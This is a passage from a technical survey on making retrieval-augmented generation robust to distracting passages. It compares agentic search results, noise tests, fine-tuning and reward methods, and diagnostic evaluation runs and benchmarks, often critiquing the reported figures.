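OpenAI's o3 model proposed web pages as evidence for each clue, and human annotators checked them or searched for replacements. To find distractors, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected pages from Google's results for them. Many of the distractors should therefore match one clue but not the others. The corpus has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents and 76 distractors per question.

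Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The table compares BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong dense retriever. "Evidence found" is the share of the evidence documents that the agent retrieved across all its searches. "Citation precision" is the share of its citations that point to evidence documents.

| Agent | Accuracy | Evidence found | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
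| GPT-5 | 55.9 → 70.1 | 61.7 → 79.0 | 71.8 → 83.4 |
| o3 | 49.3 → 63.5 | 56.6 → 73.2 | 86.7 → 91.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 28.7 → 42.9 | 35.5 → 52.6 | 50.8 → 60.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 → 36.1 | 23.0 → 50.8 | 35.1 → 58.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 → 35.4 | 16.4 → 36.9 | 37.0 → 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 → 28.7 | 22.8 → 35.3 | 52.1 → 64.9 |

Every agent did better with the better retriever. Better retrievers tend to return more misleading distractors, but any harm from these was smaller than the benefit of finding more evidence. Agents can also make up for much of a retriever's weakness by searching repeatedly. When the whole question was the query, BM25 returned only 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top five results, but GPT-5 found 61.7% of them with BM25 by making about 23 searches of its own.

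Weak retrieval also produced misplaced confidence. With BM25, GPT-4.1's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 69 percentage points. Since it was right only 14.6% of the time, it must have been greatly overconfident. Nearly two-thirds of its citations also pointed to documents outside the labelled evidence.

When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the relevant documents directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B reached 83.3%, compared with 10.4% when it had to search. These tests removed both the distractors and the need to search, so they don't show how much each contributed to the errors. Adding the hard negatives to the complete evidence would separate the two effects.

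More reasoning improved results in this setting. These are the figures for gpt-oss-20b with the dense retriever:

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Evidence found | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13.4 | 17.4 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 29.9 | 41.3 | 13.6 |
| High | 34.6 | 49.3 | 23.9 |

This doesn't contradict the NoisyBench result, because the agent here also found new evidence. At high effort, it searched almost 13 times as often as at low effort and found nearly three times as much evidence. Accuracy rose slightly less than the share of evidence found, so the gain may have come mostly from searching rather than from thinking longer about the same text.

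To check whether a corpus built around its questions gave unrepresentative results, Chen and colleagues added general web pages until the corpus held 9.8 million documents. They call this a tenfold increase, but it is nearly a hundredfold. With Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% using the dense retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% using BM25. The dense retriever remained ahead, but these changes are small and come from a weak agent that searched about once per question. *CORE* (2026) pairs a version of the questions with a separately built corpus of 553 million documents. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) replaces the retriever with command-line tools that search the original corpus directly.

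### Adding noise to an agent's results

In *TRIO*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested agents by replacing one or three of the top five retrieved passages with passages ranked around 1,000th. Their system, also called TRIO, uses separate models to write queries, judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and answer. They compared it with several others, including Search-R1, a single model trained to alternate between reasoning and searching. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

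| System and question set | No replacement | One replaced | Three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, MuSiQue | 18.4 | 15.3 | 1.4 |
| TRIO-8B, MuSiQue | 18.6 | 17.1 | 13.5 |
| Search-R1, Bamboogle | 46.4 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| TRIO-8B, Bamboogle | 49.6 | 45.6 | 40.0 |

Search-R1's score of 1.4% on MuSiQue under the heavier noise may be a misprint. The paper gives it as 0.0144 in both its table and its text, but 0.144 would fit the other results better. On Bamboogle, almost all of Search-R1's loss came with the first replaced passage, whereas on MuSiQue, as reported, it came with the next two. A score of 14.4% would also put Search-R1 slightly ahead of TRIO-8B on MuSiQue under the heavier noise, so the case for TRIO's robustness on that dataset depends on this one number.

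The Bamboogle result is clearer, although the set has only 125 questions. Search-R1's correct answers fell from 58 to 24 after a single replacement. An agent bases its next query partly on what it has read, so one useless passage could misdirect later searches.

But as in the ReFilter noise test, the replacements can also remove evidence. Suppose a question needs two facts, and a separate search returns five passages for each, only one of which contains the fact. If three randomly chosen passages are replaced in each search, both facts remain only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. The test therefore measures how a system copes with missing evidence as well as with noise. Passages ranked around 1,000th are also likely to be easy to dismiss.

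TRIO's results suggest that an agent benefits from deciding when to stop. TRIO scored 18.6% on MuSiQue when its judge could end the search at any point within a three-round limit. With a fixed number of rounds, from one to five, it scored between 15.3% and 15.9%.

### Keeping rejected evidence on record

In *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, Dong, Lin and Ding (2026) keep a record of each document, whereas most agents either leave irrelevant documents in the context or discard them. Each record has a label (supportive, contextual or irrelevant), a summary, any useful evidence, and a confidence score. The method extends the idea behind *Chain-of-Note* to several rounds of searching, without training the model.

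After each round, the model reads all the records and looks for missing information, contradictions and unproductive lines of search. It then writes a new query or answers the question. The records of irrelevant documents are meant to stop it from repeating failed searches. If the evidence is still insufficient after the last round, the model can abstain.

The researchers removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. All versions used GPT-4.1-mini, ran for up to five rounds, and were tested on 2,000 questions from each set.

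| Version | ASQA, F1 | 2WikiMultiHopQA, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 51.1 | 64.2 |
| Without records of irrelevant documents | 48.7 | 61.1 |
| Raw documents instead of records | 39.8 | 57.2 |
| Ordinary RAG, one search | 43.3 | 42.0 |

Keeping the rejected documents on record added 2 to 3 points, and replacing raw text with records added 7 to 11. On ASQA, the version that accumulated raw documents did worse than a single search, so repeated searching can lower scores when all the text goes into the context. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need several facts, repeated searching helped even with raw text.

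Dong and colleagues also added random documents until they made up about 70% of the results, and F1 fell only slightly. But random documents are an easy test, and unlike the replacements in TRIO, these additions left the original evidence in place. The records also take many model calls. Five rounds, with three queries per round and five documents per query, would require up to 75 records.

None of these noise tests used a model released in 2026. Khatri and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash sets with one false document, but they asked it to classify the contradictions, not to answer the questions. A builder can test a newer model by giving it the same gold passages with and without near misses from the system's own retriever, at two levels of reasoning effort. Because the gold passages stay the same, any drop in performance comes from the added text, and comparing the two levels shows whether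 more reasoning reduces that drop.

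## Training a model on noisy context

Changing the instructions in a prompt recovers little of the accuracy that models lose to distracting passages. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights through further training, might recover more because the model can learn from prompts that contain such passages. What it learns depends on how developers construct the training examples.

### Building a training example

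A training example consists of a prompt and a target. The prompt contains an instruction, a question and several passages, as in a working system, and the target is the output the model should produce. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁, q, d₁ … dₖ),

where aₜ is the t-th token of the target, q is the question and d₁ to dₖ are the passages. The formula doesn't indicate which passage contains the answer. If the target is a bare answer, the model can learn only indirectly, over many examples, which kinds of passage help to predict it.

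The question about "On the Road Again" could produce four quite different examples:

| Passages in the prompt | Target | Behaviour it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage and *Smokey and the Bandit II* | "Honeysuckle Rose" | Finding the answer among distractors |
| *Smokey and the Bandit II* and other Nelson songs | "Honeysuckle Rose" | Answering from memory |
| *Smokey and the Bandit II* and other Nelson songs | "The documents do not contain the answer" | Abstaining |
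| Gold passage and *Smokey and the Bandit II* | A quotation from the gold passage, then "Honeysuckle Rose" | Locating the evidence before answering |

The second and third examples have the same prompt and incompatible targets, so the builder has to choose between them. An operator who promises that the documents support every answer needs the third example.

The builder also chooses where the irrelevant passages come from. Random documents are easy to collect, but the model can easily ignore them. Passages from the system's own retriever are closer to what the model will see in use, but some may contain a correct answer that the dataset doesn't list. If the target response is an abstention, such an example would train the model to refuse when it has the evidence.

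The order of the passages matters too, because a model trained with the best passage always first could learn to rely on position. *OpenDecoder* (Mo, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared several orders when training Qwen-2.5-3B. On test prompts with added noise, F1 averaged 30.1 over five question sets when the training prompts kept the retriever's order, 32.5 when they reversed it and 33.7 when they shuffled it. Replacing some of the shuffled passages with less relevant ones raised the score only to 34.2. Shuffling, which takes almost no computation, therefore produced most of the gain.

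### Early methods

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023), Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues tried a check that doesn't require training the generator. An entailment model tests whether the retrieved passage supports the generator's answer, and if it doesn't, the system gives the closed-book answer instead. This prevents bad passages from making the system worse than having no retrieval, but the check also rejects some good passages. Readers may also not realise that the answer came from the model's memory.

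The second method Yoran and colleagues tested was fine-tuning. According to Jin and colleagues, each training prompt contained one passage, either relevant or randomly chosen. Yoran and colleagues reported that 1,000 examples were enough to make a model robust to irrelevant passages without reducing its accuracy on relevant ones.

RAFT (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on the same specialist collection of documents that it will use later. The prompts include distracting documents, and the targets quote the relevant text before giving the answer. Some examples leave out the relevant document but keep the answer as the target, which pushes the model to memorise it. This can raise accuracy on a stable collection, but it weakens one of the main reasons for using retrieval, because replacing an outdated document no longer removes the outdated answer from the system.

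Jin and colleagues extended this kind of training to long prompts. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 50,000 examples with 40 retrieved passages each. A quarter of the examples came from Natural Questions, and the rest from datasets of conversations, fact-checking claims and multiple-choice questions. On nine other datasets, the fine-tuned models were more accurate than the ordinary chat versions given the same passages. Their accuracy also changed less as the number of passages grew.

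Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, since the test cut outputs off at 32 tokens, which favours a model trained to answer briefly. The researchers also fine-tuned models on questions and answers without passages, but they tested those models without passages too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from format. The smaller change in accuracy as passages were added is better evidence of robustness, though truncation can also affect long prompts more than short ones.

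A second version trained the models to write a paragraph identifying the relevant passages before answering. In tests on up to 1,000 questions per dataset, it did better than training on answers alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro had written the training paragraphs, so the smaller models may also have gained from imitating a stronger one. When no passage supported the answer, the researchers told Gemini to explain the answer from its own knowledge, so this version also trained the models to answer from memory rather than abstain.

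Jin and colleagues then varied the training data for Gemma-2-9B:

- **Question types:** The mixture of four sources led to better results on HotpotQA, which was not in the training data, than any one of them alone.
- **Retriever:** Training on passages from both BM25 and e5 worked best, even with two retrievers that the training had not used. A model trained only on BM25's passages adapted better to Contriever, and one trained only on e5's adapted better to BGE.
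- **Number of passages:** Training with 40 passages in every example worked better than training with 10, 20 or a varying number, even when the test prompts contained fewer.

The retriever result suggests that different retrievers produce different kinds of distractors. Anyone who changes the retriever should therefore retest a fine-tuned generator, and may have to retrain it.

### Hard distractors and answers from memory

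Amiraz and colleagues tested whether more distracting passages make better training data. They used only 800 questions from Natural Questions and a cheap form of fine-tuning, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each prompt had five passages in random order. The researchers chose the passages in three ways:

- **Retrieve** used the dense retriever's top five.
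- **Rerank** used the top five after reranking.
- **Hard** used one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones in half of the examples, and the five most distracting ones in the rest. These distractors came from both retrieval and a language model.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on other questions from Natural Questions. A question is grounded if its prompt contains a relevant passage, and ungrounded otherwise.

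| Training passages | Ungrounded | Grounded | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.8 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrieve | 21.0 | 62.4 | 46.9 |
| Rerank | 19.9 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
| Hard | 32.0 | 59.8 | 49.4 |

Training on hard distractors instead of reranked passages raised overall accuracy by 2.4 points. The model became much better at answering ungrounded questions, where the prompt contains no evidence for the answer, but its accuracy on grounded questions, where the prompt does contain evidence, fell by 3.4 points.

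The gain on ungrounded questions comes from the model's memory. In half of the Hard examples, no passage contained the answer, but the target was still the reference answer and the prompt gave the model no option to decline. The model probably learned to rely on what it already knew when the passages looked unhelpful, since 800 examples are unlikely to have taught it many facts. Its accuracy on ungrounded TriviaQA questions rose from 39.8% to 68.9%, although training used no TriviaQA questions.

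Answering from memory is very different from abstaining. At 32.0% accuracy on ungrounded questions, about two-thirds of the outputs are not correct answers, and the documents don't support the correct ones. By the earlier rule for when to answer, these questions are worth answering only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 0.47 times the reward for a right one. For questions about a company's private files, the model may have no relevant memory, so the same training could teach it to guess.

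The Hard set also differs from the others in two ways. Its distractors are stronger, and half of its examples lack a relevant passage, compared with probably about a fifth for ordinary retrieval. A Retrieve set with the relevant passages removed from half of its examples would have shown which difference mattered, but the researchers did not include one.

Part of the test favoured the Hard set as well, because the researchers built some of the test prompts in the same way. This table separates the kinds of test prompt for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions:

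| Training passages | Retrieved test prompts | Reranked test prompts | Hard test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.2 | 50.7 | 31.0 |
| Retrieve | 54.9 | 54.4 | 39.1 |
| Rerank | 53.6 | 55.9 | 39.1 |
| Hard | 51.8 | 50.8 | 47.6 |

On the two kinds of test prompt that a real retriever would produce, training on hard distractors did worse than training on ordinary search results. On reranked prompts, it was barely better than no training. Amiraz and colleagues call the test a balanced mixture of the three kinds, but the overall scores match the scores for each kind only if about half of the prompts were Hard. If each kind made up a third of the test, the advantage of Hard over Rerank would shrink from 2.4 points to about half a point.

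Results for this model were similar on the other three question sets, and Hard training never gave it the best score on ordinary prompts. Hard training did help the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, beating both alternatives by 1 to 5 points on ordinary prompts, but it lost by about 4 points on Natural Questions. Hard distractors may therefore be more useful for small models, but a builder should test them on the system's real search results before relying on them.

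### Rewarding the right evidence

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with reasoning models in *Lost in the Noise*. The paper's training set, NoisyInstruct, covers mathematics, programming, science, conversation and other tasks. Each example combines a question and answer with a distractor, a hint, both or neither. A hint is a passage that gives useful background without stating the answer.

The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several attempts at each question, a reward scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome-only reward checks only the final answer and its format, so it can't distinguish an answer based on the evidence from one based on memory or luck.

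The paper's rationale-aware reward, RARE, adds a second check. While reasoning, the model must copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked section. A judge model compares that section with the reference passage for the question and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose that a model makes three attempts at the question about "On the Road Again", and that both rewards have equal weight:

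| Attempt | Outcome-only reward | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the gold passage, answers "Honeysuckle Rose" | 1 | 2 |
| Cites the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage, answers "Honeysuckle Rose" | 1 | 1 |
| Cites the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage, answers "Smokey and the Bandit II" | 0 | 0 |

Only the second reward favours the first attempt over the second attempt. The method needs a reference passage for every question it is used on. It teaches a model to find evidence that is present, which is a different skill from recognising that evidence is missing.

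The next table shows results with hard negatives on NoisyBench, the paper's test of how reasoning models handle distractors. "All sets" is the paper's harmonic mean over 11 datasets. "Retrieval" is the arithmetic mean of the three retrieval sets, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Measure | No training | Supervised | Outcome-only reward | With RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | All sets | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
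| Qwen3-4B | Retrieval | 26.5 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | All sets | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Retrieval | 18.4 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | All sets | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Retrieval | 48.3 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the retrieval scores of all three models. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages existing abilities. Jin et al. and Amiraz et al. found gains from training, but they trained models that don't reason at length and tested them on tasks close to the training tasks, so the results don't contradict each other.

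For Qwen3-4B, the rise from 24.6 to 33.4 is unreliable because the same untrained model averages 32.7 with hard negatives in the paper's main results, almost as much as the best trained version. The two untrained averages differ mainly because of two datasets. Qwen3-4B scores 59.3 on competition mathematics and 60.7 on science questions in the main results, but only 14.4 and 20.8 as the baseline for training. Training raised these to 25.5 and 36.8, still far below the main results. The gain of about 3 points on retrieval is more credible because the untrained model's retrieval scores are nearly the same in both sets of results.

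The random-document results for Qwen3-4B contain another error. The paper reports an average of 55.5 for training with RARE, a 55% improvement over the untrained model's 35.7. But the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is about 44.7, which makes the improvement 25%.

The distilled Llama model has the same baseline in both sets of results, so its gains are easier to trust. Outcome-only reinforcement learning raised its score from 26.0 to 47.0 on MultihopRAG and from 8.1 to 34.3 on MuSiQue. Adding RARE lowered these scores to 45.0 and 30.3. For retrieval, the evidence for reinforcement learning is therefore stronger than the evidence for the RARE reward, which raised the two Qwen models' scores by about 2 points and lowered the Llama model's by 3.

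The training prompts were limited to 4,096 tokens, while most of the test distractors were longer than 12,000. Jin and colleagues' findings about the number of passages suggest that longer training prompts might have helped more. They would also have needed more compute, and the judge already took up half of the graphics processors during training of the two smaller models.

### Changing how the model reads passages

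*Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) gives a more general argument for why ordinary fine-tuning falls short. It argues that a language model's fixed number of layers is too small to filter out noise effectively, and that ordinary fine-tuning can disturb the model's attention pattern. This is plausible because the same weights control both how much attention a distractor gets and how the model connects the useful words to each other, so suppressing the distractor can damage those connections.

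The paper proposes a different fine-tuning method and reports that it filters noise while still using relevant passages. According to the paper, the method does not fully solve the problem because it starts from an already trained model. Training from scratch might work better, but the researchers lacked the computing power to try it.

OpenDecoder gives the model some help with the filtering. A retriever scores every passage, but most systems discard the scores before the generator reads the text. Mo and colleagues feed them into the attention calculation. They divide each passage's score by the highest in the set, so scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 become 1, 0.75 and 0.25. The question and instruction always get 1. Attention then becomes

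softmax(S · QKᵀ / √d) V,

where QKᵀ / √d contains the model's usual raw attention scores, S contains the passage scores, and V contains the information that the model takes from each token. A token with a raw score of 4 keeps that score in the best passage, but gets 1 in a passage with a quality score of 0.25. Before the final normalisation, its weight falls from e⁴ to e¹, or by a factor of about 20. However, a negative raw score moves up towards zero, so the formula doesn't reduce attention to every token in a poor passage. The researchers fine-tune the model with these scores in place, which lets it adapt to them.

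The full version adds a relevance score from a language model and a prediction of how well the search went, both at half weight. During training, each prompt contained the top five search results, three passages from further down the ranking and two irrelevant ones, in random order.

Mo and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-3B on five question sets with three kinds of context: ordinary search results, a noisy mixture made the same way as the training prompts, and only irrelevant documents. RbFT is an earlier method that trains a model to detect faulty passages and extract useful information. The table shows average exact match scores.

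| Method | Search results | Noisy mixture | Only irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.2 | 28.5 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.2 | 28.1 | 20.7 |
| RbFT | 31.3 | 28.7 | 21.9 |
| OpenDecoder | 32.0 | 30.8 | 23.9 |

Average F1 on search results rose from 17.4 without training to 29.7 with ordinary fine-tuning and 34.9 with OpenDecoder. Much of this increase probably reflects shorter answers, because F1 penalises extra words. The untrained model's exact match is higher than its F1, so the researchers must have used the looser version of exact match, which allows extra words. By that measure, ordinary fine-tuning helped only when every document was irrelevant. Any correct answers in that setting had to come from memory or luck, as with ungrounded questions in the study by Amiraz and colleagues.

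OpenDecoder beats ordinary fine-tuning by 2.7 to 3.8 points, which is better evidence that the quality scores help. But it divides each score by the highest one, which hides whether all the passages are poor. Scores of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.02 become 1, 0.75 and 0.25, just as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 would, so the model can't tell from the scaled scores when it should ignore every passage.

OpenDecoder also relies on the retriever's scores, so it would direct attention towards hard distractors, which usually score highly. The irrelevant documents in these tests came from outside the top search results, where scores are a much better guide to relevance. Performance dropped sharply when scores were calculated to fall exponentially with rank, probably because even the top passage then had a weight of only about 0.4, compared with 1 for the question.

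### When to train and when to filter

Filtering takes little computation once the passages have been reranked, and it works with any generator, including closed commercial models, but it can remove the gold passage. Training leaves the evidence in the prompt and adds no step for each question. However, the builder needs a model that allows fine-tuning and questions with known answers, and has to repeat the training when the generator changes. OpenDecoder also requires access to the model's attention calculation, which rules out most commercial services.

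The computation needed for training varies widely. Amiraz and colleagues train on 800 examples, or roughly 2 million tokens over three passes through the data, assuming about 130 tokens per passage. Jin and colleagues train on long prompts, which for Gemma amount to about 1.6 billion tokens over four passes. Reinforcement learning needs additional computation to generate and judge several attempts for each example.

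A reasonable approach is to filter first, then measure how often the generator still fails when the gold passage is in the prompt. If such failures are rare, training has little to improve. If they are common, a small LoRA run on the system's own search results takes little compute and is a reasonable first test, especially when the operator expects to keep the same open model and retriever for some time. With Llama-3.1-8B, such training raised accuracy on grounded questions by about 6 points. Removing a single hard distractor gained the same model 6.7 points in the earlier test with a gold passage. The two tests used different prompts, so the results show only that the possible gains are similar in size.

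The training prompts should match what the generator will receive after any filtering, with the passages shuffled. If the documents must support every answer, the model should be trained to abstain when the prompt lacks evidence. There is little evidence on how well this works, and when Joren and colleagues tried it, the model gave more wrong answers. Builders should therefore record abstentions and wrong answers separately. If the training doesn't reduce wrong answers, they should keep a check on whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question.

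It also helps to train a second version on the same questions with only the gold passages, then test both versions on the same noisy prompts. Both will have learned to answer briefly, so any advantage of the first is more likely to come from practice with noise. If they perform equally well, the distractors in the training data did not help.

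## Testing a whole system and locating its errors

Tests of a reranker, a pruner or an abstention rule change one component and keep the rest fixed. A builder also needs to know how the assembled system performs and which component to repair when it gives a wrong answer. Four runs over the same questions usually identify that component, which overall accuracy doesn't do.

### Four runs on the same questions

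The builder chooses questions with known answers and gold passages, keeps the model and the scoring rule the same, and runs the system in four ways:

1. **Closed-book:** the model gets no documents.
2. **Gold only:** it gets the gold passages and nothing else.
3. **Real retrieval:** it gets whatever the system would normally put in the prompt.
4. **Added noise:** it gets the prompt from the third run plus several near misses from the same retriever, with nothing removed.

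The builder also records whether the third prompt contained the gold passage. These invented results cover 100 questions:

| Closed-book | Gold only | Real retrieval | Added noise | Gold passage retrieved | Questions | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Yes | 45 | Works as intended |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | Yes | 20 | Right, from documents or memory |
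| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | No | 11 | Retriever error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | 6 | Generator error |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | No | 5 | Retrieval spoiled a right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Yes | 5 | Generator fails under extra noise |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | 8 | Generator or reference at fault |

Accuracy is 25% closed-book, 92% with gold passages, 70% with real retrieval and 65% with added noise. The 22-point gap between gold passages and real retrieval consists of 16 questions for which the retriever missed the gold passage and 6 for which the generator received it but answered incorrectly. Better retrieval could therefore recover more answers than training the generator to ignore distractors.

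The rise from 25% to 70% is a net figure. Retrieval corrected 50 answers but spoiled 5, a fifth of those the model had right from memory.

The eight questions in the last row should be read by hand, since the fault may be a wrong reference answer or an output format that the scoring rejects. Abstentions should be marked separately. The closed-book run needs its own instruction, because a model told to answer only from documents should decline every question when it has none. It also helps to repeat the third run unchanged. If 3% of questions change outcome on identical prompts, a similar amount of change between two different runs is little evidence of a real difference between them.

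### Following the evidence through the system

A gold passage can be lost before retrieval begins. Muthyam split the source texts for 500 questions into chunks and discarded very short ones. With 80-token chunks, 23 questions lost their answer at this stage, compared with 3 for 140-token chunks. Muthyam then separates three later failures: the retriever misses the source text, the answer doesn't make it into the final prompt, or the generator has the answer and doesn't give it.

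Muthyam also gave each retrieved chunk a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced by a random one. The last column shows exact matches divided by the share of prompts that contained the answer, calculated from the published averages.

| Chunks replaced | Hit rate | Answer in prompt | Exact match | F1 | Exact match / answer in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.711 | 0.672 | 0.421 | 0.548 | 0.63 |
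| 20% | 0.639 | 0.604 | 0.373 | 0.485 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.561 | 0.541 | 0.339 | 0.442 | 0.63 |

F1 fell by about a fifth, and so did the share of prompts containing the answer. The generator used the evidence it received about equally well at every noise level, so missing evidence can account for the whole decline. Random replacement removes evidence, as it does in the ReFilter and TRIO noise tests, so this experiment doesn't measure distraction. The fourth run above therefore adds passages without removing any. The study is also a single-author preprint that tests one small, old generator, and its table of averages by noise level starts at 10%.

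A retriever can find the right financial filing and still miss the evidence in it. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (Kobeissi and Langlais, 2026) examines this with 150 questions from FinanceBench, a question set about companies' reports to the US securities regulator. One question asks for the packaging company Amcor's net receivables at the end of fiscal 2020. The answer is on page 49 of the annual report, in a balance sheet that also gives the 2019 figure.

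The researchers searched in three ways: across all filings, within the correct filing only, and within the correct pages only. Any improvement from the first search to the second measures how much picking the wrong filing hurt the results, and any improvement from the second to the third measures how much missing the right page hurt them. Methods that were better at finding the filing tended to find more of the right pages too, but they still missed some pages within the correct filing. The researchers reduced these misses by training a model to rank pages, then searching for chunks only within the top 20.

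This approach suits any corpus of long, repetitive documents, and it needs only the page numbers of the evidence. Scoring the final answers needs more care. For questions about figures, Kobeissi and Langlais accept an answer if any number in it is within about 3% of any number in the reference. If a reference mentions the year 2020, an answer that mentions 2019 would pass.

### Measuring when retrieval makes things worse

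*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) turns the question-by-question comparison into three metrics. The score f(q, k, o) is 1 if the model answers question q correctly with k passages in order o, and 0 if not, and f(q, 0) is the score for its closed-book answer.

- The **no-degradation rate** is the share of cases in which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0), so that retrieval does no worse than no retrieval.
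- **Retrieval size robustness** is the share of cases in which the result with k passages is at least as good as the result with every smaller number tested.
- **Retrieval order robustness** is the average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of f across different orders of the same passages.

The researchers took 500 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA. They retrieved 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages with BM25 and a dense retriever, and arranged them in ranked, reversed and random order. When answers are marked right or wrong, a case scores 1 on the last metric if all three orders give the same result and about 0.06 if they don't. An average score of 90% therefore means that order changed the result in roughly 11% of cases.

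With a plain prompt, all 11 models scored above 80% on all three metrics, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues call these scores surprisingly high. For most models, average accuracy rose with more passages, though answers to individual questions kept changing from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

Mistral-Large is an example of how much the remaining failures can reduce accuracy. It beat o3-mini when neither had documents, but with retrieval it did worse than o3-mini and worse than it had without documents. Retrieval made its answers worse on about 14% of all questions. If the model had kept its original answers to those questions, its accuracy would have been about 12 points higher.

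The no-degradation rate can make this kind of damage look small. A question that the model gets wrong without documents can't get worse, so it always counts as a success, and a model that got every question wrong without documents would score 100%. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly without documents and retrieval spoils its answers to 14% of all questions, it has lost nearly a quarter of its correct answers. This also helps explain why some larger models had lower rates than smaller ones, because they had more correct answers to lose. A builder should also report the spoiled answers as a share of those the model got right without documents.

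With another prompt, the model first wrote a closed-book answer and then saw it alongside the passages. Robustness improved consistently, but the best accuracy the model could reach with retrieval seemed to be lower. A prompt that asked the model to pick out the relevant passages before answering did not improve robustness.

Some of the measured changes are probably grading errors. Llama-3.3-70B graded the answers, and its grades matched GPT-4o's on 93% of a sample of 2,000.

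### Why chosen distractors give a bleaker picture

Cao and colleagues attribute their better results to realistic retrieval, since earlier studies often used passages written or selected to mislead. This explains part of the difference, because a test with chosen distractors puts a harmful passage in every prompt, while ordinary search results include several relevant passages for some questions and no hard distractor near the top for others.

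The two kinds of study also use different baselines. Amiraz and colleagues measured the losses of 6 to 12 points from a hard distractor against results with the gold passage alone. Reported as the share of answers that did not get worse, those results would be at most 88% to 94%, which would also sound like high robustness. Comparison with closed-book answers is an easier test, because a system can answer better than it does without documents and still fall well short of what the documents allow.

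Testing a generator with deliberately chosen distractors shows how it fails when the retriever returns a misleading passage, while tests with real retrieval measure how often such passages cause errors on a given set of questions. The rate measured on Wikipedia questions is a poor guide to the rate in a different collection, such as one of near-identical contracts.

### Public benchmarks

The Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB), from which Wu and colleagues took their news questions, was an early attempt to test separate abilities. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, defined four:

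- answering when some documents are related but lack the answer;
- declining when all of them lack it;
- combining facts from several documents;
- detecting factual errors in documents after a warning that there may be some.

The benchmark has 600 basic questions, plus 200 for each of the last two abilities, half in English and half in Chinese. ChatGPT's accuracy on the English questions fell from 96.3% without noise to 90.0% when 60% of the documents were noise and to 76.0% when 80% were.

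These results are now out of date. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) reused the benchmark with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Noise severely reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy but did not reduce GPT-4o-mini's. On questions that need several documents, raising the noise from zero to 40% lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 55% to 34% and GPT-4o-mini's only from 82% to 80%.

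The newer model may be better at ignoring noise, or it may remember the answers. RGB used what was then recent news so that models would have to read the documents, but this doesn't work for later models trained on the same news. Amamou and colleagues credit GPT-4o-mini's stored knowledge. Testing the model on the noise questions closed-book, without the documents, would help show which explanation is right.

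Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, avoid the problem by replacing a fact in the documents, such as a date, with another value of the same type. They test each question with three different values. A model that answers from memory will then fail. But if the model knows the real value, the test also measures whether it trusts the document over its memory, which is a different skill from ignoring distractors.

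*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses specialist documents, and is unrelated to the training reward of the same name. A language model generated its 48,322 questions from facts extracted from 527 documents on finance, economics and policy. The researchers tested nine models on about 6,000 of the questions while altering the questions, the documents or both.

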